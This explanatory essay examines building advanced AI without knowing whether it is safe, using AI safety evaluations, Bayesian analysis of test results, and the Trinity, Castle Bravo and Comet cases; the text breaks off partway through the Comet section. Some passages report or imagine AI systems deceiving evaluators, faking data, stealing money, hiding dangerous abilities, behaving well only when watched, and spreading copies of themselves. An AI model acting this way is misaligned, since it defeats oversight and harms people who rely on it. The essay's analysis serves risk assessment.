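# The "walking blind" scenario: building advanced AI without knowing whether it is safe

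## What it means to build AI without knowing whether it is safe

In the "walking blind" scenario, people build or use a dangerous AI system without knowing how dangerous it is, either because they have no information about its safety or because their information is badly wrong. Unlike reckless builders, who see the danger and accept it, they would have built something else, waited, or stopped if they had seen it.

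The concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. These are structured tests of what dangerous things a model can do or is inclined to do. In one kind, called red-teaming, testers attack the system on purpose to find its faults. The difficulty at the leading companies is usually the limits of what these tests establish, rather than a complete lack of testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several gaps: even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, scores on standard tests do not reliably predict risk in real use, and for most risks there is little systematic data on how often harm occurs or how bad it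 is.

### Four states of knowledge

Safety information is evidence that should change a careful person's estimate of how likely a system is to cause serious harm. Someone about to train, use or release a system can relate to that information in four ways.

One possibility is well-founded confidence. Suppose a company fears that its chatbot gives a certain kind of harmful answer to 1 in 100 hostile prompts. It tries 520 such prompts, the number in a public test set called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be about 0.5%, so the company has good reason to think the rate is lower. Kaur calculates an upper limit of about 0.57% from a clean run of that length. These conclusions hold only if the trials are roughly independent and the prompts resemble what users will really type.

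A company can also have no evidence either way about whether a model is safe. For example, it might let its own engineers use a newly trained, larger model for programming (an internal deployment) before anyone has checked whether the model can break into computer systems.

Confident error is a firm belief that is false. It usually rests on false reassurance, which is evidence that seems to show safety but does little or nothing to establish it. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a small case from OpenAI in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the people scoring it to be grasping the object. Testing too little is probably a more common source of false reassurance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation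 of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes an experiment with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. The agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run. Repeated runs suggested that its success rate was above 90% on only about 6 of them, so anyone who had stopped after one run would have overestimated its reliability.

The last state is knowing risk-taking, in which people understand the danger and go ahead. Katja Grace describes it in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts. She imagines a developer who must either deploy the largest model to date or call the project off. The developer believes that models become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and that there is a 1% chance this model is the dangerous one. She values humanity's future a great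 deal, but less than ten times as much as her own career. A 1% chance of losing that future is therefore an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career to her, while calling off the project would seriously damage her career. If it ended her career, she would need to value the future at a hundred careers before stopping made sense to her. If she expects someone else to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping would prevent even less harm. In Grace's other example, a client believes that AI systems are slowly disempowering humanity, but still pays $100 for an AI lawyer instead of $10,000 for a human one because his own contribution to the problem is tiny.

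Walking blind covers the two middle states, no information and confident error. Taking a known risk can end in the same catastrophe, but the remedy is different. Grace's developer already has an estimate of 1%, and a better safety test would not change her decision unless it changed that estimate substantially. Someone who is walking blind would act differently on learning the truth, so a workable test for doubtful cases is whether correct information, delivered in time, would have changed the decision.

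A company, or even one person, can be on both sides of this distinction at once. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, collects statements by leaders of AI companies about the dangers of what they are building. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". If we take them at their word, both men knew they were taking a risk with the technology as a whole. Yet Legg's tenfold range also reflects how little anyone knows, and a person who accepts the general danger can still be quite wrong about the particular model their company is about to release.

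### Who does not know

Asking whether "the developer" knew is too simple, because engineers may know something their managers do not, a company may know something its regulator does not, or the whole field may be ignorant.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how a company can know things about its product that public authorities do not. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a representative case of humans undermining a test. The cars carried software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Regulators drew the natural conclusion from the test results and were confidently wrong, but the people who had programmed the cars were not misled.

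Knowledge inside a company can fail to reach its leaders. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that organisations may suppress internal concerns about AI risk. Information also gets lost when people condense it. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives each system a single top-level grade so that non-technical users can answer a yes-or-no question such as whether to buy it. MLCommons publishes the benchmark's limitations alongside the grades, but a buyer who reads only the grade knows less than the people who computed it. The grades are also calibrated against the best accessible AI systems of the day, so a good grade means that a system does well by current standards. If every current system shares a fault that no one has thought to test for, the grade will not reveal it.

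This shared ignorance is harder to fix because no one in the field has the answer, so someone has to do new research to find it. A frank conversation or a leaked memo can help only when someone already knows, as when an engineer knows something a manager does not.

### Why a trained model can do things that nobody specified

A programmer who writes ordinary software spells out what it should do. The software may contain mistakes, but it can send email only because someone wrote code for that. AI developers instead start from a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, according to *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024). Nobody builds the internal mechanism by hand, so the process can work without anyone understanding the mechanism.

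In a May 2023 talk, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI described the process in two steps. In the first, developers collect enormous amounts of text from the internet, mostly without choosing among it, and then "crank the handle", in which an automatic process adjusts the model until it imitates the text. Alexander Saeri, who wrote up the talk, puts this step at 90 to 99% of the total computation. Because the text includes computer code, legal analysis, chemistry and sales patter, a model that imitates it well picks up some ability in all of them, including abilities no engineer asked for. In the second step, which Garfinkel calls nudging, developers reward some responses and penalise others. Nudging mostly changes how, when and whether the model uses an ability, so the ability itself may remain.

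Unwanted tendencies can enter at either step. A model may imitate bad behaviour in the text, or the nudges may be badly chosen. Garfinkel's example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in one exchange produced a sentence no programmer had written: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Misalignment is the general name for an AI system's tendency to act in ways that its developers and users do not want. Sometimes the cause is a small mistake. Kovařík and colleagues mention a typing error that reversed a sign in the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that training maximised inappropriate content.

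Grace and colleagues record the objection that this situation is not unprecedented, because drug development also proceeds partly by trial and error, with little understanding of mechanism. That seems right, and it shows that people can have well-founded confidence in something they do not understand, provided that they test it well. But Kaur points out that early drug approvals relied on the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence of safety, and that the failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement for trials large enough to detect the harm in question.

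### Three arguments from 2023

In 2023, three writers described how developers could cause a disaster without intending to. All three made arguments about systems that did not yet exist rather than reporting findings.

The longest story is Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on his blog Cold Takes. It begins with modest commercial systems such as customer-service bots, which give false information about products, insult customers, or explain how to do something illegal. The companies sensibly respond by setting up situations that provoke the bad behaviour, then penalising it and rewarding better answers. The faults become much rarer, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody can sell a bot that insults people.

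Years later, AI systems do scientific research and devise trading strategies, and the faults return in a more serious form. A system fakes data to support its claim of an improved algorithm, or meets its profit target by exploiting a security hole to take money from other people's accounts. The companies apply the remedy that worked before, and the number of incidents falls again.

Karnofsky gives three possible explanations for the fall in incidents: training may have made the systems less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when they would get caught, so that they behave well only under observation. The incident count drops in all three cases. In an imagined argument between two colleagues, a manager points to a chart of plummeting incidents and projects that a big enough model "should essentially never have a concerning incident". The other has just spoken to the head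 of "digital neuroscience", the team that tries to read a model's internal workings. That team spent about a week studying a system that had stolen money, but could not explain why the system did so.

Karnofsky thinks the details of his story are very unlikely to match the future, and he concedes that his case for worrying about misaligned AI is not "anywhere near watertight". A reader of the LessWrong copy of the essay objected to the episode in which an AI fakes data, pointing out that ordinary code could run the new algorithm on test cases and record the real results, so the AI could not invent them. This works well for anything a computer can measure directly, but it helps less where human judges have to decide whether, say, a piece of scientific advice was any good. Towards the end of the story, cooperating AI systems steal from banks, readings of their internal workings are worrying,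 and many people demand a halt. Those who continue after that have been warned, and they do so largely because of competition between companies and countries.

In Garfinkel's scenario, the developer remains unaware of the danger for longer. It is 2035, and a company called AICorp is trying out AgentAI, which can carry out long-term plans and far exceeds human skill at many tasks. AICorp found dangerous abilities during internal testing and believes it has removed them, but the system still has them and is just not using them. Vast numbers of copies run with full internet access, too many to monitor closely, and they keep changing with experience. Some begin to use the hidden abilities. By the time anyone grasps the extent of the problem, the damage is done or the copies have spread like computer worms. Contrary to the usual advice, caution contributes to the problem in this scenario. AgentAI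 is a great leap beyond anything previously deployed partly because cautious companies have been holding systems back, so AICorp has little experience with anything similar.

In both stories, most of the harm comes after the system is in use. Korzekwa argued that it is a mistake to assume this. He wrote that many proposals for regulating AI follow the pattern of product safety, in which developers build a product, test it, and then either release it or send it back. That works for a car, since a faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on a public road. He gave two reasons why it would fail for advanced AI. Nobody can yet reliably check a finished system, and a sufficiently capable system could do harm during development and testing, for example by copying itself over the internet or manipulating the staff. His evidence, in February 2023, was indirect. He cited the Morris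 worm, a program with no intelligence that reached an estimated 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers within 24 hours in 1988, and a game-playing AI that ran up its score through a glitch in the game. Neither shows a trained model escaping from a laboratory. If he is right, though, a developer can be walking blind well before release, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development.

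### What a passed test is worth

All three arguments depend on people drawing too strong a conclusion from a good result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong a conclusion the result justifies.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is unsafe, and that safe systems pass a certain test 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe, and 855 of those would pass. How strongly a pass indicates safety depends on how many of the 100 unsafe systems also pass.

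| How often unsafe systems pass | Safe systems passing | Unsafe systems passing | Chance that a system is unsafe after a pass | Chance that it is unsafe after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 90% | 855 | 90 | 9.5% | 18% |

With the more accurate test, 20 of the 875 systems that pass are unsafe, so a system that passes is less than a quarter as likely to be unsafe as it seemed before the test. With the less accurate test, 90 of the 945 that pass are unsafe, so the developer learns little from a pass. Yet both developers see the same result, which is that their system passed.

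*Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a form of the rule that shows why. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds that the system is unsafe start at 1 to 9. A pass on the sharper test multiplies those odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A pass on the blunter test multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes them. The starting odds also matter. In an example from the entry's supplement, a drug test catches 95% of heroin users and correctly clears 90% of non-users, but only 3% of the population uses heroin, so a person who tests positive has just a 22.7% chance of being a user.

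The rate at which unsafe systems pass safety tests is hard to measure directly, because a developer would need a supply of systems already known to be unsafe in the way that matters. Parts of it are easier to measure. *AILuminate* tries to minimise the false-safe rate, which is how often its automatic graders mark a rule-breaking answer as acceptable. But even a perfect grader can only judge the answers it is given, and a rare fault may produce no rule-breaking answers during testing.

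Kaur calculates how quickly a test loses value as the fault it looks for becomes rarer. The calculation assumes that an unsafe model gives harmful answers twice as often as an acceptable one. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a 10% chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.8%. At 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 7.9%. At 1 in 100,000, it stays at practically 10%. A clean run of this length is therefore almost worthless as evidence against rare faults, and a fault that would cause a catastrophe may well be rare. Longer tests help up to a point, but Kaur's more useful advice is to look for tests that safe and unsafe systems answer differently. One success with an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than five successes with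 an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

An impressive figure can also rest on a weak assumption. Kovařík and colleagues construct a deliberately naive safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their example, a company starts with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned. It assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, then runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. A misaligned assistant would have a 0.99^1000 chance of producing that result, so the odds of misalignment drop to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the assistant misbehaves at the same rate in tests as in use, which fails if a model can tell when it is being tested.

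### Four questions to ask of any case

To find out whether people were walking blind, and how that happened, it helps to ask four questions in each case. What did they believe about the danger? What was true? Where did their belief come from? What corrected it, and did that happen before or after the harm?

Korzekwa quotes a low-stakes example, though it is only an anonymous programmer's recollection from an internet forum. The programmer was evolving a program to classify images, and after about an hour it performed so well that it seemed to have learned to tell them apart. It had actually learned to time how long each image took to arrive. The programmer had drawn the test images from two databases, one slower than the other, so the delay revealed which database an image came from, and therefore its class. The programmer grew suspicious and caught the mistake because the evolved programs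 looked too simple for such good results, and past experience suggested that those results should have taken much longer. A less experienced programmer, or one facing a deadline, might have accepted the score.

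## Trinity and Castle Bravo: two bomb calculations

In 1942, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had to settle a safety question by calculation. They could not run a test and correct any fault afterwards, as a programmer can with an image classifier, because a test with the wrong result would have killed everyone. Their answer was right. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory the project had created, calculated the power of a new hydrogen bomb, but it exploded with about three times the force they expected.

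### Could a nuclear explosion set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of theorists met at Berkeley. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, they were studying a weapon in which a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would heat deuterium until its light nuclei fused. One of the group, Edward Teller, noticed that such explosions would produce heat without precedent on Earth, which might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world.

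Oppenheimer traveled by train to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Teller said in an interview on Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the group a separate place to work.

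Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, had worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react. He said this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer on his return. According to Ord, the danger had seemed real only because Teller had started from very pessimistic assumptions.

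This kind of burning can spread through air only if, at some temperature the bomb can reach, fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires a very high temperature. The merged nucleus then breaks up. In the most favourable case for a fire, it becomes a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times what an atom releases in an ordinary chemical fire. The fragments strike other nuclei and heat them, which could keep the reaction going. But some of the energy passes to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

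Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not rule this out. Wartime secrecy prevented external review. Ord adds that the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which left them open to motivated reasoning.

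Accounts differ on whether physicists had ruled out atmospheric ignition by the Trinity test in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at Trinity, where he worried only that a component he had worked on would fail. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible. But Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says on the center's website that by one account Fermi put the chance as high as 10%, and that the reassuring calculations came only after the test.

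Matheny's timing is hard to reconcile with Bethe's recollection or with Ord's history, in which the physicists began calculating at once in 1942. It may come from the date of the best-known written analysis, August 1946. Bethe, recalling the event 46 years later, may err in the other direction. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down the concern that had lingered in 1945. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was defending the safety of hydrogen bombs, and this comparison helped his argument.

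A similar doubt reached Hitler in Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be absolutely certain of keeping a fission reaction under control. According to Ord, Heisenberg gave him no final answer, and Hitler was not pleased at the prospect of the Earth turning into a glowing star.

### What the 1946 report concluded

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the August 1946 report, which stayed secret until 1979. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic case, nitrogen nuclei react as often as their physical size would allow, and every reaction releases the full 17.7 million electronvolts. Even then, the air lost energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature.

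They called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". It falls as the temperature rises, to a minimum of about 1.6 according to Wellerstein, so in the worst case radiation would remove energy about 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplied it. The three found this margin uncomfortable, given how much they did not know. But the factor gets that low only at tens of billions of degrees or more, whereas a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

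A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. Alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller fireball into the cold air around it. In a fireball big enough to avoid this loss, escaping X-rays would collide with the hot electrons and take away still more energy, which would help to stop the reaction.

The report ended less confidently. It left open a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and it warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the world. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

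In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and Wellerstein reports that they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a specially built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data. The measured rate was lower than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the true margin was wider than calculated. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", although the models turned out to be good.

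The 1946 analysis missed a reaction in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke note that bomb tests doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere in the 1960s. This effect was trivial compared with igniting the atmosphere, but three experts on nuclear reactions had overlooked the reaction despite examining nitrogen with great care.

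### Where "three in a million" comes from

Popular accounts often say that the physicists put the chance of ignition at three in a million. The figure comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly*. In Nautilus's version, three in a million was the limit Compton set for going ahead with the project, and the scientists' estimate was "allegedly" below it. Horgan, citing the same interview, gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

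In the Nautilus version, the famous number is an upper limit that one administrator set, and retellings give different values for it. It is also hard to see how the physics could have produced it. A calculation of energy gains and losses gives a ratio, such as 1.6, which implies that the air either burns or does not. To turn that ratio into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Bethe said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's own calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. The interview was given 14 years after the test, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at Los Alamos believed in 1945.

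### Castle Bravo

The United States detonated the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Sources differ slightly on its predicted yield. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT), Ord's later report gives 5, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* gives about 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly double the top of the predicted range and more than 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

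The error concerned the bomb's lithium fuel. Lithium comes in two main forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When neutrons from the first stage of the bomb strike lithium-6, they produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute nothing, and they removed much of it before the test. But fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, as the online forum thread *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?* explains. Ord states that the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. American designers later made lithium-7 the standard main ingredient of their hydrogen bombs.

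Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died, which caused an international incident. A full count of the harm would also include any later illness among the islanders.

The designers were confident in their mistaken forecast. According to a 2015 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), they had claimed that the lithium reaction would not be important. Ord and colleagues say that the designers understood the underlying theory but worked with too narrow a model of what would happen inside the bomb. They did not discover the error until the bomb exploded. The planners knew that the bomb was dangerous, but they were walking blind about how far the danger would reach. The government wanted the test and probably would not have cancelled it because of a correct forecast, but planners who expected 15 megatons would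 have had good reason to clear a larger area.

### How much two cases can show

Ord is less impressed by the success at Trinity because of Castle Bravo. The scientists who got Castle Bravo's yield wrong had spent much longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than the 1942 group. He argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1% before anyone staked humanity on it. He is not sure it was, since a somewhat similar calculation later failed.

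The two calculations differed in how much error they could tolerate. The Bravo designers had to predict the bomb's yield, so a large mistake in either direction would have made their answer wrong. The physicists studying ignition only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could choose assumptions that overstated the danger at every step. At the temperatures a bomb actually produces in air, fusion could have been three times as strong as they thought without making any practical difference.

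Ord's comparison is stronger on the kind of mistake involved. The Bravo team left out a reaction, and using pessimistic figures for the reactions in a model does not protect against omitting one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller accepted this when they allowed for some other mode of burning.

One failure in two calculations is very little evidence about how often such calculations go wrong. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. At the low end, there would be a 2.5% chance of at least one failure in two, and at the high end the same chance of at least one success. Even this range assumes that the two cases are a random sample, whereas people remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong. Calculating a real error rate would require a list of all comparable predictions, including those that came true.

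One failure can still refute the claim that such failures do not happen. At Castle Bravo, leading physicists with ample resources and a strong reason to be right overlooked a process that dominated the result. Nobody has made close to a million calculations of this kind, so it is hard to believe the chance of a serious flaw is as low as one in a million.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this point into a formula. Suppose that experts analyse a possible catastrophe and conclude that its probability is one in a billion. Strictly speaking, Ord and colleagues argue, the experts have given the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

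P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first product is the risk that the experts calculated, weighted by the chance that their argument is correct. The second is the risk if their argument is wrong, weighted by the chance of that.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens is 0.000001 × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a million. The chance that it is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, ten of which come from the possibility of a flaw. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

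| The argument's own estimate | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 in a million |

Reducing the argument's estimate a thousandfold hardly changes the total risk here, but checking the argument well enough to make a flaw ten times less likely removes most of it. The formula also covers claims of impossibility, since P(X) can be above zero even if P(X|A) is zero, as Bethe believed it was for ignition. When the calculated risk is large, say 10%, the correction makes almost no difference.

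Flaws can enter in three places. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The theory may be sound but the model based on it may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

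Ord and colleagues used retractions in biomedical journals to gauge how common serious flaws are. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. The true rate of flaws could be higher, since retractions cover only those that someone notices, but Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. One in a thousand is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem, not a measured rate for physics.

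P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate, and much of the dispute is about its value. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, started up, physicists analysed the fear that it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that. They repaired the argument and put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

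Some of the probabilities of disaster claimed for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, were much smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a less than 1 in 10^40 chance of a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is that reliable. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure so low.

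A flaw in a safety argument could mean that the risk is lower than the experts said, rather than higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. No argument is perfect, but the paper argues that having several independent ones helps, because all of them would have to fail. For example, the physicists who studied black holes at CERN argued that any black hole would evaporate, that one which did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and that the long lives of dense stars rule out the dangerous kinds in any case.

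The formula still permits actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not end the world. With no plausible way for the pencil to cause that disaster, refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument depends on being able to tell plausible mechanisms from implausible ones. Teller's worry about nitrogen was plausible in 1942, because a known reaction released energy and nobody had yet compared the energy gained with the energy lost.

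### Häggström's comparison with GPT-4

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Trinity with OpenAI's 2023 release of its language model GPT-4. In its technical report, OpenAI considered whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, abilities that matter in many scenarios of AI catastrophe. The company concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" this and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this wording eerily similar to the end of the 1946 report. He observes that in both cases people acknowledged that their knowledge was incomplete and went ahead.

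He writes as if the 1946 report came before Trinity, but it came 13 months later, so nobody read its closing doubts before the test. This error weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because physicists who still wanted better evidence in 1946 are very unlikely to have had it in July 1945.

A more serious objection is that P(X|not A) was far smaller for GPT-4, so similar words of doubt implied much less danger. If the physicists had been wrong about ignition, the bomb would have killed everyone, whereas if OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-4, a catastrophe would still have required the model to use the ability, escape notice, and be capable of enormous harm once loose. OpenAI could also have withdrawn it at an early sign of trouble. This objection seems right about GPT-4, even though OpenAI had nothing like the physicists' theory to calculate from. It becomes less reassuring as models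 grow more capable, and Häggström's main subject is the release of GPT-5 and its successors.

Häggström concedes that no one has reliable probabilities of catastrophe for new AI models. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar worry with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on, had warned against the launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to work with rough expert judgement.

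Häggström also warns against judging each release on its own. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of causing human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Physicists in the bomb programme also had to reassess their risk. As weapons grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to many megatons, the estimated margin against ignition shrank, and the physicists repeated their calculations and measurements.

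## The de Havilland Comet: a test that misled its designers

The designers of Castle Bravo discovered the flaw in their calculation when the bomb exploded. An aircraft manufacturer can check its calculations more safely, by stressing part of a real aircraft in a laboratory until it breaks. De Havilland, a British company, tested the cabin of the Comet this way. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers on scheduled flights. The test cabin survived about 18,000 simulated flights, but two Comets later broke up in the air, one after 1,290 real flights and the other after 900.

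### Why flying wears out a cabin

A paper clip survives one bend but snaps if someone keeps bending it back and forth. Metal fatigue is similar, although the loads can be too small to bend the metal visibly. Each time a load comes on and off, a tiny crack may grow a little, usually from a hole or corner where the stress (force per unit area) is highest. The official British inquiry report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), includes a note on fatigue by three expert assessors. They explained that the closer the repeated stress is to the stress that would break the metal at once, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. Supposedly identical parts can also have very different lifetimes, which engineers call scatter.

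An airliner's cabin goes through one such cycle on every flight. The air at cruising height is too thin to breathe, so the pressure inside the cabin has to be higher than the pressure outside. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, gives typical figures of 0.8 atmospheres inside and 0.2 outside at 12,000 metres. The cabin swells slightly as the aircraft climbs and shrinks again as it descends.

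The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. At that height its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference of about 8.25 pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual. The structure also had to be light enough for the aircraft to carry a profitable number of passengers.

Engineers had known about fatigue for more than a century. Wilhelm Albert published the first article on it in 1837, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a history by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. By 1951 gusts had caused the wings of some transport aircraft to fail unexpectedly early, and manufacturers had begun to test wings under repeated loads. But until about mid-1952, manufacturers assumed that a cabin strong enough to pass a single high-pressure test was also safe from fatigue.

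### What de Havilland tested

The Air Registration Board, which set the British airworthiness rules, required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. Its engineers believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in normal use, and the Board agreed.

The company built two sections of cabin for these tests. It pressurised the 26-foot front section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. The engineers meant to check that the cabin would hold pressure, not to measure its fatigue life, but the results added to their confidence. Passenger flights began on 2 May 1952.

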